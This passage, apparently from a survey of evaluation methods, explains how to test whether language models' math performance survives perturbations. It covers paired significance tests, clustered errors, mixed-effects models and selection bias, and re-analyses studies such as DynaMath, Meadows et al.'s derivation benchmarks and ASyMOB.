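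Ignoring the pairing usually makes a real effect harder to detect. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compared three ways of solving altered problems with a chi-square test. That test assumes the groups are independent, but all three methods were given the same 1,000 problems, as the paper points out. Only 16% of 445 papers on benchmarks ran any statistical test, according to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. Readers can't always run a paired test themselves, because it needs the result on every problem and papers often publish only totals. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* had this problem when re-analysing GSM-Symbolic, a set of GSM8K variants.

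Miller also gives a formula for the number of problems a test needs. To detect a true gap δ in 80% of cases at the 0.05 level, a researcher needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² V/δ²

pairs, where V is the variance of the within-pair differences. If the pairs behave like Model 1's, V is 0.136, and a 6-point gap requires about 300 pairs. If they behave like Model 2's, V is 0.056 and about 120 are enough. Halving the gap to be detected multiplies the number of pairs by four.

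A statistically significant gap may be small. In one example from Kübler and colleagues, an average drop of 0.79 points across several large benchmarks had a p-value of about 0.00002. Many of a model's results may also change without producing a significant gap. If a change of names made a model fail 40 problems it had solved and solve 40 it had failed, McNemar's test would give p = 1, because it tests only for a net change.

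Testing many models also raises the chance of a false positive. If a perturbation has no effect on any of 20 models and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one result has p below 0.05 is about 64%. Corrections such as Holm's, which requires smaller p-values when there are more tests, reduce this risk.

### Consistency over several variants

Contrast consistency and worst-case accuracy give credit only when every answer in a set is right, so they fall as the set grows. Suppose a model answers each version of a problem correctly with probability 0.9, independently of its other answers. It will get all five variants right with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and all ten right with probability 35%, though it is equally reliable on each variant. It would also have a 59% chance of getting five out of five on the same unaltered problem, so a low score doesn't show that the model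 is sensitive to the changes.

A model's answers to variants of the same problem are rarely independent. If a model averages 90% accuracy over five variants, its consistency (the share of problems it solves in every variant) would be 90% if it always failed the same tenth of the problems, and 50% if it failed a different tenth in each variant. Consistency therefore provides information that average accuracy doesn't, but readers also need to know the number of variants to interpret it.

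*DynaMath* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tests models that take pictures as well as text. It contains 501 mathematics problems written as computer programs, each of which can generate variants with new numbers, functions or diagrams. Each model answered ten variants of each problem. GPT-4o got 63.7% of all the variants right, but it got all ten right for only 34.7% of the problems. The second figure would have been about 1% if all the variants had been equally difficult and the answers independent, and 63.7% if the model had always solved either all the variants of a problem or none. So GPT-4o's success depended heavily on the underlying problem, but it also depended on the variant.

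Zou and colleagues define "reasoning robustness" as worst-case accuracy divided by average accuracy, which is 0.54 for GPT-4o. This ratio also falls as variants are added, so it can be compared only between tests with the same number of variants. The 20 science and engineering students who took the test averaged 77.3%, although Zou and colleagues describe the variations as posing no challenge to humans. There is no worst-case score for the students, but over ten variants it would presumably also have been lower than their average.

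### Asking the unchanged problem again

A language model can give different answers to the same problem because it normally picks each piece of text at random from a list of likely continuations. A setting called *temperature* controls how much it favours the most likely one. At temperature zero it should always pick the most likely one, but Kübler and colleagues note that rounding errors can still change the output, depending on the hardware and on which other requests the computer is processing at the same time. Some pairs will therefore flip even if the perturbation has no effect.

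Researchers can measure this by running the unchanged problems a second time and scoring the two runs like an original and a variant. If a model solves a problem with probability q, the chance that it succeeds on the first run and fails on the second is q(1 − q). With q = 0.9 for every problem, the model on average solves 90 of 100 problems on the first run and fails 9 of those on the second, so the flip rate is about 10% without any perturbation. Model 1's flip rate of 11.1% is hardly higher. The score gap doesn't have this bias, because on average as many problems go from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

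*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes such a retest, using flawed items that the model should have rejected. In one group of 18, Anthropic's Opus 5 rejected 9 in the first run and 8 in the second, but only 11 of the 18 verdicts were the same. Opus 5 must have lost four of its nine correct rejections and gained three new ones, a flip rate of 44% on unchanged items. In six of the eight comparisons in this retest, however, at most one verdict changed. Run-to-run variation evidently differs a lot between sets of problems, so it's best to measure it on the problems used in the test.

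Zou and colleagues collected five answers to each of 501 questions. On average, 94.1% of GPT-4o's answers agreed with its first one, which they take as evidence that chance doesn't explain the low worst-case scores. For GPT-4o, this figure is not strong evidence on its own, because a model whose usual answers were all right but that gave a different answer 5.9% of the time would get all ten variants right only 54% of the time. The argument is stronger for the open model Qwen2-VL-72B, whose answers agreed 98.9% of the time. At that rate, a model whose usual answers were all right would still solve all ten variants about 90% of the time. Qwen2-VL-72B's worst-case accuracy was 28.3%, about half its average of 55.1%, so most of the difference must have a cause other than chance.

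Repetition also shows which failures are stable. For 21.8% of the problems, GPT-4o could solve some variants but gave the same wrong answer to another variant every time. One problem that came close to this pattern showed the graph of |x − a| and asked whether the function is differentiable at x = 0. The graph has its sharp corner at x = a, but GPT-4o kept placing it at 0. The model answered one variant correctly in every repetition and gave the same wrong answer to another in 90% of them.

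If a researcher tries several variants of a problem and keeps one that the model fails, the control needs equally many attempts at the original problem. A model that solves a problem with probability 0.9 has a 41% chance of failing it at least once in five attempts. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduces MASTER, an automated search for variants that a model fails, and controls for this well. Two models answered the unaltered problems as many times as MASTER had queried them, which raised the failure rate, but MASTER's variants raised it more in every setting. The models also made five more attempts at each variant they had failed and still failed often, so the first failures were not just unlucky single attempts.

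Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero unless the aim is to study the model at that setting. Suppose a model must choose between two one-word answers, and picks the right one with probability 0.6 on the original problem and 0.4 on the variant. At temperature zero, it will always get the original right and the variant wrong, so a 20-point difference on this problem becomes a 100-point one. Han and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, so some of their flips may come from similarly small shifts in probability.

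It is better to ask each problem several times and average the results. In Miller's example, where the probability of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two answers per problem reduce the variance of the score by a third, and four halve it. More answers can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that averaging often helps a lot when the comparison is paired. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two typical models has to be about 11 points to be significant without pairing or averaging, about 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both.

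### Starting only from solved problems

Altering only the problems that a model has already solved creates a drop in accuracy even when the perturbation has no effect. For example, a solver that gets every problem right with probability 0.8, whatever the wording or numbers, solves about 800 of 1,000 problems. If a researcher alters only those 800, the solver's original score is 100%, but it gets only about 640 of the variants right, or 80%. Its accuracy appears to drop by 20 points, and it would drop about as much if the solver tried the same 800 problems again unchanged.

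*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* selects its problems in this way. The researchers ran three models on 2,000 GSM8K problems and kept the 1,885 that GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, had solved. They then changed the numbers and kept the 732 variants that passed their checks. For each model, they report a "conditional drop" measured from 100%. For GPT-OSS, this creates the bias just described. The other two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma4, had not solved all the selected problems, so their accuracy on the originals was below 100%.

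| Model | Score on the 2,000 originals | Score on the 732 variants | Reported drop | Difference between the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 94.3% | 87.8% | 12.2 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.0% | 80.6% | 19.4 | 2.4 |
| Gemma4 | 81.4% | 74.2% | 25.8 | 7.2 |

The last column isn't the true gap either, because the 732 problems are probably easier than the full 2,000. For DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma4, we can estimate an upper limit on the gap. DeepSeek-R1 solved 1,659 of the 2,000 originals, so it solved at most 88.0% of the 1,885 selected ones. Gemma4 solved at most 86.3% of them. If the 732 problems are typical of the 1,885, the gap is at most 7.4 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 12.1 for Gemma4, well below the reported 19.4 and 25.8. Calculating the true gap would require each model's score on the 732 originals, with a second run for GPT-OSS.

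The issue is even clearer in the results on MAWPS, an older collection of arithmetic word problems. All three models scored higher on the altered problems than on the full set of originals (GPT-OSS, for instance, went from 95.9% to 98.8%), but the paper still reports a drop for each model because it measures from 100%. The paper fairly warns that the results don't describe a random sample of the original problems, but that doesn't justify using 100% as the starting point.

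The flip rate has the same bias, since it also counts only solved originals. The solver with 80% success has a flip rate of 20%, although its score gap is zero. A researcher can avoid the bias by altering all the problems, or by using one run to choose which problems to alter and another to measure the static score.

### Variants of one template

Researchers often generate many variants from one *template*, a problem with placeholders for names or numbers. The variants are not independent, because a model that can solve one can usually solve the others. Say there are 100 templates with 50 variants each, and a model gets 80% of the 5,000 problems right. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of 0.6 points. But if the model solves either all the variants of a template or none, there are only 100 independent results and the standard error is 4 points, seven times as large.

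Most cases lie between these extremes. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which add a correction to the ordinary variance:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

Here sᵢ is the score on problem i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different variants from the same template. When a model tends to solve or miss variants of a template together, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. With m variants per template and a correlation ρ between their scores, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. A correlation of 0.2 would raise the standard error in the example from 0.6 to 1.9 points.

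Miller found effects of this size in real tests. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has grade-school math problems in several languages, the ratio was 1.88.

A simple way to analyze a score gap is to take each of the 100 templates, subtract the average score on its variants from the score on its original, and treat the differences as the data. Generating more variants soon stops helping, because there are still only 100 templates. McNemar's test also needs independent pairs. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) removed information from 53 language puzzles and applied the test to individual questions. Questions about the same puzzle are related, so the p-values may be too small. The paper also compared whole-puzzle scores with a different test, which avoids this problem.

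The claim being made determines whether the choice of templates should count as a source of error. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) gives guidance on this for the US standards agency NIST. According to NIST's *New Report*, it distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the particular questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on all questions of that kind. Someone interested only in these 100 templates can ignore the uncertainty from choosing them. A claim that a model has or hasn't learned a rule also covers problems outside the templates, so it needs the wider error bars.

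A *mixed-effects model* deals with templates in a different way, by giving each one its own level of difficulty. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, used one of this form in their re-analysis of GSM-Symbolic:

log(q/(1 − q)) = α + βV + uₜ.

Here q is the probability of a right answer, and q/(1 − q) is the odds. V is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant. The term uₜ represents how much easier or harder template t is than average. It is a *random effect*, meaning that the method treats the templates as a sample and estimates how widely their difficulty varies. The *fixed effect* β is the effect of the perturbation, which is the same for every template. The analysis compares variants with originals while allowing for differences in difficulty between templates.

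The same change in odds can produce different gaps in percentage points. If the perturbation halves the odds of success, a template the language model solves 90% of the time falls to 82%, and one it solves half the time falls to 33%. The mixed-effects model accounts for this, but a plain average of score gaps would make the second template look much more sensitive.

Długosz and colleagues fitted the equation to 2,000 resampled versions of the data for each language model, drawing whole templates at random so that the variants of a template stayed together. They found a significant effect of the perturbation in 8 of 20 models, before correcting for the number of tests. They had first tried a single fit per model, but some of those fits failed. The two methods disagreed in several cases about whether an effect was significant, so a result close to the 0.05 threshold may depend on the fitting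 method.

When each question is answered several times, mixed-effects models can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which a group of language models scored about 83% on average. When reading simple tables, the language models were fairly consistent on each question but did better on some questions than on others. When judging logical arguments, they more often gave inconsistent answers to the same question, and the questions were more alike in difficulty.

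## What do perturbed derivations show about learned algebra and calculus?

Word problems test reading as well as mathematics, so a model that fails an altered one may have misread the story. A *derivation*, a list of equations in which each follows from earlier ones, leaves much less to misread. A program can also generate any number of derivations, change one feature of each and compute the new correct answer. Meadows and colleagues, whose renaming of variables with Greek letters was described earlier, built a large test this way in 2023. The models they tested are old now, but their results show how much the conclusion can depend on the choice of score.

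### Generating derivations with SymPy

Meadows and colleagues used SymPy, a free *computer algebra system*, which is a program that manipulates formulas by exact rules. Their generator works as follows:

1. It picks a letter at random, applies an operation such as a logarithm or an addition, perhaps applies a few more, and gives the result a name. This produces a starting equation, or *premise*, such as Q(x) = log(x) or z(n, f) = f + n.
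2. It picks one of 18 operators, an equation from the derivation so far and, if the operator needs one, a second input.
3. SymPy applies the operator, which gives the next equation.
4. The generator stores an *annotation* with the new equation, recording the operator and its inputs.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the derivation is long enough.

A short derivation of this kind could look like this:

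| Step | Annotation | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Premise | Q(x) = log(x) |
| 2 | Differentiate equation 1 with respect to x | d/dx Q(x) = d/dx log(x) |
| 3 | Evaluate the derivative in equation 2 | d/dx Q(x) = 1/x |

The operators include the four arithmetic operations, powers, integration, and substituting one equation into another. Setting up a derivative and evaluating it count as separate operators. The generator rejects equations longer than 250 characters and trivial ones such as x = x, and it takes about seven seconds per step on an ordinary laptop.

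The researchers turned this material into two yes-or-no tasks. In *derivation step classification*, the model reads a derivation of two, three or four steps and decides whether it is *coherent*, meaning that applying the final annotation gives the final equation. In half the cases, the researchers made the derivation incoherent by replacing the final equation with one that SymPy produced using a different operator, or the same operator with different inputs.

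*Calculus classification* has no annotations. The model gets an expression, a variable and a result, such as log(x), x and 1/x, and must decide whether the result is the derivative of the expression. A separate version uses integrals instead. The wrong results look as similar as possible to the right ones. For example, the derivative of −T + sin(U) with respect to T is −1, and the wrong result is 1.

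Meadows and colleagues tested five *encoders*, small BERT-family models that read a whole text and output a label instead of continuing it. Two were SciBERT models, which had extra training on scientific papers, and one was MathBERT, which had extra training on mathematical text. The researchers fine-tuned each encoder separately for each derivation length and each calculus operation, with 20,000 to 32,000 examples. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got only four solved examples in the prompt and had to answer without a chain of thought. They answered 200 test questions per length or operation, compared with 4,000 for the encoders.

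### The four perturbations

Three of the perturbations preserve the mathematics, so the correct label stays the same. Annotation replacement alters it and reverses the label.

| Perturbation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Variable renaming (both tasks) | E(n, x) = n + x | α(β, γ) = β + γ |
| Expression exchange (step task) | E(n, x) = n + x | n + x = E(n, x) |
| Equation conversion (calculus task) | log(x), x, 1/x | Q(x) = log(x), x, dQ(x)/dx = 1/x |
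| Annotation replacement (step task) | The annotation that produces the correct final equation | The annotation that produces the incorrect one |

To see why the label reverses, call the original annotation a and the equation it produces A. The incorrect equation B comes from another annotation, b. There are then four possible inputs:

| | Final equation A | Final equation B |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation a (static) | Coherent | Incoherent |
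| Annotation b (perturbed) | Incoherent | Coherent |

These four inputs make a small contrast set. A model that uses only the equation, or only the annotation, will get exactly two of them right.

### Results on derivation steps

Meadows and colleagues mainly report F1 scores, here averaged over the three lengths:

| | Static | Renamed | Exchanged | Annotation replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoders | 79.8 | 70.3 | 69.0 | 63.4 |
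| GPT-3.5 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 63.5 | 56.8 |
| GPT-4 | 78.0 | 78.2 | 74.3 | 54.7 |

Precision is the share of sequences labelled "coherent" that are coherent, and recall is the share of coherent sequences that get this label. A program that labels everything "coherent" has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 66.7. Meadows and colleagues point out that the encoders' scores on perturbed sequences are at most 4 points above this baseline, and conclude that most encoders fail to generalise.

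The decline is milder when measured by accuracy. The encoders' accuracy fell about 8 points, from 79.4% on the static set to 71.7% on the renamed derivations and 71.5% on the exchanged ones. This is still well above the 50% scored by the program that always outputs "coherent".

Renaming made no difference to GPT-4. Expression exchange lowered its accuracy by 2.1 points, which could be due to chance with 600 derivations. Meadows and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data included plenty of Greek letters, as well as equations with the function on the right. The encoders' fine-tuning data had no Greek letters, and its functions were mostly on the left.

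Annotation replacement hurt both groups most. Did the models simply ignore the annotation? A model that does so gives the same output for equation A under both annotations, and is therefore right exactly once. Its accuracy after the replacement must be 100 minus its static accuracy. The actual results were higher:

| | Static accuracy | Prediction if the annotation is ignored | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
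| Encoders, 2 steps | 88.6 | 11.4 | 86.5 |
| Encoders, 3 steps | 81.5 | 18.5 | 59.2 |
| Encoders, 4 steps | 68.0 | 32.0 | 48.4 |
| GPT-4, 2 steps | 88.0 | 12.0 | 64.5 |
| GPT-4, 3 steps | 77.5 | 22.5 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4, 4 steps | 68.0 | 32.0 | 42.0 |

The difference between the last two columns is the share of pairs that the model gets right both times minus the share it gets wrong both times. It is zero for a model that ignores the annotation and averages zero for one that guesses. For the encoders it falls from 75 points with two steps to 41 with three and 16 with four, and for GPT-4 from 53 to 28 to 10. Both used the annotation in short derivations but hardly responded to it in long ones. With four steps, their accuracy after the replacement was below 50%, so their outputs matched the old label more often than the new one.

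For the GPT models, Meadows and colleagues offer another explanation. The four examples in the prompt all ended with the same operation as the unaltered test derivation, and the researchers kept these examples when they replaced the annotation, which changed the correct label. A question about integration could therefore come with four examples of differentiation, which were less useful because they gave no context for the new operator.

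The researchers' own trials of different prompts give a rough idea of how much matching examples matter. On two-step derivations, GPT-4 scored 83 F1 with randomly chosen examples and 90 with examples of the right operation. Losing the matching examples might therefore lower the score by about 7 points, but annotation replacement lowered it by 22. Four examples of the wrong operation may mislead a model more than random ones do, so the mismatch could explain more than 7 points of the drop. Running the perturbed questions with matching examples would show how much it explains. The encoders had no examples in their input, so their drop needs a different explanation.

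### An 80-point drop in calculus

The two largest drops in the study were on the calculus task. Both versions of SciBERT, fine-tuned on integration, lost about 80 F1 points after equation conversion. The case-sensitive version's F1 fell from 97.2 to 17.0, which looks much worse than guessing, but its accuracy was 54.2%, slightly better than guessing.

The two numbers together show what happened. Let A be the accuracy and q the share of sequences that the model labels "coherent". If half the sequences really are coherent, then

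F1 = (q + A − ½)/(q + ½).

With A = 0.542 and F1 = 0.17, q is about 0.05. SciBERT labelled only about 5% of the sequences "coherent", and it must have found about 9% of the coherent ones and 99% of the incoherent ones. It had collapsed onto one label. The same calculation for the other tests, again assuming that half the sequences are coherent, gives:

| Test of SciBERT on integration | Accuracy | F1 | Share labelled "coherent" |
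|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 97.1 | 97.2 | About half |
| Renamed | 68.1 | 75.8 | 82% |
| Easier, one-variable problems | 58.0 | 67.1 | 78% |
| Converted to equations | 54.2 | 17.0 | 5% |

Accuracy differs by less than 4 points between the one-variable problems and the converted ones, but F1 differs by 50. Most of the F1 gap comes from whether the model mislabeled coherent sequences or incoherent ones. F1 ignores incoherent sequences that the model correctly rejects, so a model that labels nearly every sequence incoherent scores close to 0, and one that labels every sequence coherent scores 66.7.

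The collapse is still a serious failure, because the mathematics had not changed. The static sequences contained bare expressions, so the equals signs and the notation dQ(x)/dx were new to the fine-tuned models. SciBERT may have taken the unfamiliar format as a sign of a wrong result. A classifier outputs "coherent" when an internal score passes a cut-off, so the correct integrals may still have scored higher than the incorrect ones, with nearly all of them below the cut-off. Accuracy and F1 can't show whether they did. Not all encoders had this weakness, since the case-sensitive version of BERT kept 85.2% accuracy on the same converted problems.

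Equation conversion raised GPT-4's F1 from 60.0 to 68.5 for integration and from 55.2 to 72.9 for differentiation. Meadows and colleagues attribute this to missing information in the original sequences, which don't show whether the task is to integrate or to differentiate. The encoders had learned which operation to perform from thousands of examples of one operation, but the GPT models had to infer it from four. Writing dQ(x)/dx reveals the operation. A perturbation can therefore preserve the answer and still make the question clearer for some models.

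### Easier problems

Someone who can differentiate cos(ax) − z should also be able to differentiate cos(x). Meadows and colleagues tested this with 1,500 one-variable calculus problems on encoders fine-tuned only on problems with at least two variables. The encoders' accuracy fell from 88.8% to 59.0%. Longer calculations or harder rules can't explain a drop on simpler problems, so this is better evidence of a shortcut than most score gaps. GPT-4's accuracy, averaged over differentiation and integration, stayed close to the modest 62% it scored on the unperturbed problems.

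The researchers also tested models on shorter derivations than those in their training data or prompts. SciBERT, fine-tuned on four-step derivations, scored only 11.0 F1 on two-step ones, with an accuracy of 52.7%, because it again labelled almost all of them "incoherent". GPT-4, with four-step examples in the prompt, did better on two-step derivations (77.5%) than on four-step ones (68.0%).

Meadows and colleagues write that none of the encoders generalised to fewer steps, but their accuracy figures don't fully support this. The encoders could sometimes handle slightly shorter derivations, though most did poorly on the shortest ones. All five encoders fine-tuned on four-step derivations were 0.6 to 6.9 points more accurate on three steps than on four, and fell to between 52% and 59% only on two steps. The encoders fine-tuned on three steps were 8 to 24 points less accurate on two.

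### Which operators the models found hardest

Averages can hide which rules a model has trouble with, so Meadows and colleagues also compared each model's outputs across mathematically equivalent versions of the same derivation. They sorted the derivations by whether a model got every version right, every version wrong, or only the static version right. GPT-4 got every version right for 64.7% of derivations and every version wrong for 12.0%, compared with 62.7% and 7.0% for SciBERT. Getting only the static version right was uncommon, at 1.7% for GPT-4, 5.0% for SciBERT and 9.0% for MathBERT.

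Substitution was among the most common final operations in the derivations that the models got wrong in every version. Suppose equation 1 is Q(x) = log(x) and equation 2 is Z(x) = Q(x) + x. Substituting the first into the second gives Z(x) = log(x) + x. To check this, a model has to find both equations from their numbers in the annotation, locate Q(x) in one of them and replace it with the right side of the other. The result has no symbol that marks it as a substitution, the way a plus sign marks addition.

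Integration and differentiation were among the easiest operators, and Meadows and colleagues think this is because each operator leaves a distinctive symbol. Setting up an integral puts an integral sign in front of both sides of an equation. A model could label many integration steps correctly by matching the word "integrate" in the annotation to that sign, without being able to integrate. So high scores on these operators are weaker evidence of a learned rule than a high score on substitution would be.

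The encoders had particular trouble with an operator that gives a new name to an expression from earlier in the derivation. On more than a quarter of the derivations that ended with this operator, MathBERT got the static version right and all the perturbed versions wrong. The operator's annotation doesn't refer to any earlier equation, so the model has to work out where the expression came from. GPT-3.5 could explain what the operator does, even with the perturbed prompts. But explaining a rule is a different task from applying it, and GPT-3.5 had a lower static accuracy than any of the encoder groups.

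### Writing whole derivations

Yes-or-no tasks give a model a 50% chance of guessing right and reveal little about how it reached its answer. In *Controlling Equational Reasoning in Large Language Models with Prompt Interventions*, Meadows, Valentino and Freitas (2023) had models write the derivations themselves. In one prompt, q(a) = eᵃ and G(a) = −eᵃ + d/da q(a), and the model must derive −eᵃ + d/da q(a) = 0 and then e^G(a) = 1. The derivative of eᵃ is eᵃ, so G(a) is 0 and e^G(a) is e⁰, which equals 1.

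The researchers fine-tuned four models from the T5 family, with 220 or 770 million weights, on 15,300 derivations from an improved version of the generator. They prompted GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two open models, LLaMa-2-7B and Llemma-7B, with five examples. They then perturbed the test problems in four ways. Variable renaming and expression exchange work as before. *Alternative goal* changes the final equation to a different one that follows from the same second-to-last step. *Step removal* deletes intermediate results from the prompt, such as the evaluated derivative in the example, leaving the mathematics the same but giving the model less help.

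They scored the outputs automatically with ROUGE and three other metrics that compare a model's text with a reference derivation. ROUGE measures how many words and word sequences the two texts share. The ROUGE score of FLAN-T5-base, one of the smaller fine-tuned models, fell from 87.3 to 24.4 when Greek letters replaced the variables. T5-base, which is the same size, fell only from 88.6 to 80.2, and the two larger models lost 4 and 7 points. Neither model size nor the fine-tuning data can therefore explain FLAN-T5-base's large drop.

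After renaming, FLAN-T5-base wrote 43 equations with unbalanced brackets, up from 2, and 23 without an equals sign, up from 1. At least part of the collapse was therefore a failure to write well-formed equations with the new symbols, which can happen whether or not a model knows the algebra.

The researchers also read 750 derivations themselves, 50 originals and their four perturbed versions for each of three models. They counted a derivation as correct if its equations were consistent, it applied the operators properly and it reached the exact goal. Skipped steps, repetition and harmless extra equations were allowed. Here are the ROUGE scores and the percentages that the human readers found correct:

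| | Original | Renamed | Exchanged | New goal | Steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, ROUGE | 82.8 | 81.6 | 80.9 | 82.1 | 75.6 |
| FLAN-T5-large, ROUGE | 91.2 | 85.1 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 80.7 |
| Llemma-7B, ROUGE | 75.7 | 73.9 | 73.0 | 74.9 | 62.6 |
| GPT-4, correct | 98 | 96 | 92 | 100 | 80 |
| FLAN-T5-large, correct | 98 | 68 | 62 | 92 | 76 |
| Llemma-7B, correct | 70 | 70 | 64 | 76 | 36 |

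FLAN-T5-large has a higher ROUGE score than GPT-4 in every column. Human readers rated the two equal on the original problems and GPT-4 better on every perturbed set. Expression exchange lowered FLAN-T5-large's ROUGE score by only 3.3 points, but its share of correct derivations fell by 36 points.

Overlap metrics can score a wrong derivation too high and a correct one too low. One false equation makes a derivation wrong but changes little of its text. A correct derivation that skips steps shares less text with the reference, and GPT-4 skipped about twice as many steps as the larger fine-tuned models. Those models had learned to match the references' level of detail, which raised their overlap scores whether or not the algebra was right.

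With 50 derivations per cell, each counts for 2 points. GPT-4's drop of 6 points after expression exchange is a net loss of three derivations, which could be chance. FLAN-T5-large lost 15 or more derivations under both preserving perturbations, far too many to be chance. Step removal increased GPT-4's errors from 1 to 10, which Meadows, Valentino and Freitas describe as 1000% more reasoning errors. The rise is probably real, but the percentage depends heavily on the baseline being a single error.

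Simple counts of surface errors agreed with the human readers better than ROUGE did. They also showed which mistakes particular changes cause. After expression exchange, the number of equations with the same text on both sides, like x = x, rose from 2 to 26 for FLAN-T5-large and from 1 to 21 for T5-large. These models may have learned to replace the left side of an equation with its right side because the function was nearly always on the left in their training data. GPT-4 wrote one such equation after the exchange and none before.

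### ASyMOB and the models of 2025

Newer models can write out long solutions, and the questions have become harder too. Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2025), in *ASyMOB*, start with 100 university-level problems, which they call seeds, on integrals, limits, series, differential equations and a family of functions called hypergeometric. From these they generate more than 35,000 variants. The problems contain formulas and almost no text. (An earlier version had 17,092 problems, according to a summary by the Ramanujan Machine project, so figures from the two versions differ.) One of the seeds is a limit:

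| Version | Problem, as x approaches 0 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | (2 tan(x/2)/x)^(3/x²) | e^(1/4) |
| Symbolic | A · (2 tan(Bx/2)/(Bx))^(3C/(Bx)²) | A · e^(C/4) |
| Numeric | The same with A = 17, B = 91 and C = 57 | 17 · e^(57/4) |
| Equivalence | The seed with its exponent multiplied by sin²(−Fx) + cos²(Fx), which is always 1 | e^(1/4) |

Symbolic and numeric variants have new answers but are meant to be solvable by the same method as the original problem. For example, Shalyt and colleagues allow ∫x²eˣ dx to become ∫x²e^(Fx) dx, which only needs an extra substitution. They rule out changing x² to x^(2B), because the solver would then need a more advanced function. Equivalence variants keep the problem mathematically the same but replace one or more factors of 1 with complicated expressions equal to 1. SymPy grades each answer by simplifying its difference from the reference answer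 or by substituting random numbers into both, so a correct answer in an unusual form still counts.

Here are some of the scores, in percent, for models working without code:

| | Seeds | Symbolic | Numeric | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 78.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 75.9 | 72.6 | 84.7 |
| o4-mini | 95 | 71.8 | 78.1 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 53.4 |
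| GPT-4.1 | 79 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 34.5 | 32.3 | 9.3 |
| SymPy (not a language model) | 100 | 56.7 | 65.2 | 21.9 |

Averaged over all models and settings, the success rate falls from 74.6% on the seeds to 46.8% on the full dataset. Equivalence variants make up more than half of the dataset, so the lower figure mostly reflects them.

Shalyt and colleagues see a possible "regime shift" in the top three models, which are much more robust than their seed scores would predict. Judging by the table, this robustness comes largely from the equivalence variants, where these three lose 10 to 16 points and the next three lose 34 to 40. The top three also solve more of the symbolic variants, but they lose 15 to 23 points on them, while GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 lose only about 14.

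The top three are all reasoning models, trained to write long chains of thought before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 solves about twice as many equivalence variants as DeepSeek-V3, although they share the same underlying model. That makes sense if the variants are hard because they require more working. The tested models could simplify each inserted expression on its own, so the weaker ones must have failed when they had to simplify such expressions within a larger problem.

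Shalyt and colleagues conclude that the drops suggest reliance on memorized patterns. But SymPy, which applies fixed rules and has no training data to memorize, also falls from 100% on the seeds to 21.9% on the equivalence variants. Its perfect seed score is partly due to selection, because the researchers used computer algebra to check the seeds. Even so, the variants must be considerably harder for a solver that has memorized nothing, and a language model could lose many points for the same reason.

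The best evidence for a shortcut comes from a much smaller change, a group of numeric variants in which every added symbol becomes a 1, so the problem is the seed with some multiplications by 1. The formulas grow only slightly, in some cases by 3% or 4%, but some models lost between half and all of their successes on the affected problems. Extra difficulty is not a plausible explanation, because anyone who can solve the original only has to delete the 1s.

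A model that can solve a problem with the letters A, B and C can also solve the numeric variant by working with letters and inserting the numbers at the end. But 12 of the 18 combinations of model and setting scored lower on the numeric variants than on the symbolic ones. The two groups don't contain exactly the same mix of seeds, and some of the numbers have ten digits, so small differences mean little. The difference was about 5 points for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

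Contamination could also contribute to the gaps, since 55 of the 100 seeds come from existing benchmarks and olympiads. To test this, Shalyt and colleagues put the seed and its answer into the prompt. On the variants with added ones, which have the same answer as the seed, GPT-4o improved by 27 points and Nemotron-Super, an open model from Nvidia, by 43.5. On harder variants, the gains were 5.1 and 6.8 points. So, as they argue, knowing the seed helps little with the harder variants. But seeing the seeds in training may also inflate a model's static score, which would widen the score gap even if the variants were unaffected.

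All these results depend on only 100 seeds. If the variants were independent, each model's overall score would have a margin of error of about half a point. Shalyt and colleagues calculate a margin of about 2.4 points, which accounts for models tending to get variants of the same seed right or wrong together. Their calculation first removes the effect of each problem's difficulty for the other models, so a claim about university mathematics in general would need a wider margin.

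Some models could also write and run Python code. This raised GPT-4o's score from 32.3% to 61.3% on the numeric variants but only from 9.3% to 15.1% on the equivalence variants. Much of its trouble with the numeric variants must therefore have come from carrying out the calculation. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse with code, falling from 78.5% to 69.5% on the full dataset.

### Tests of difficulty and of single steps

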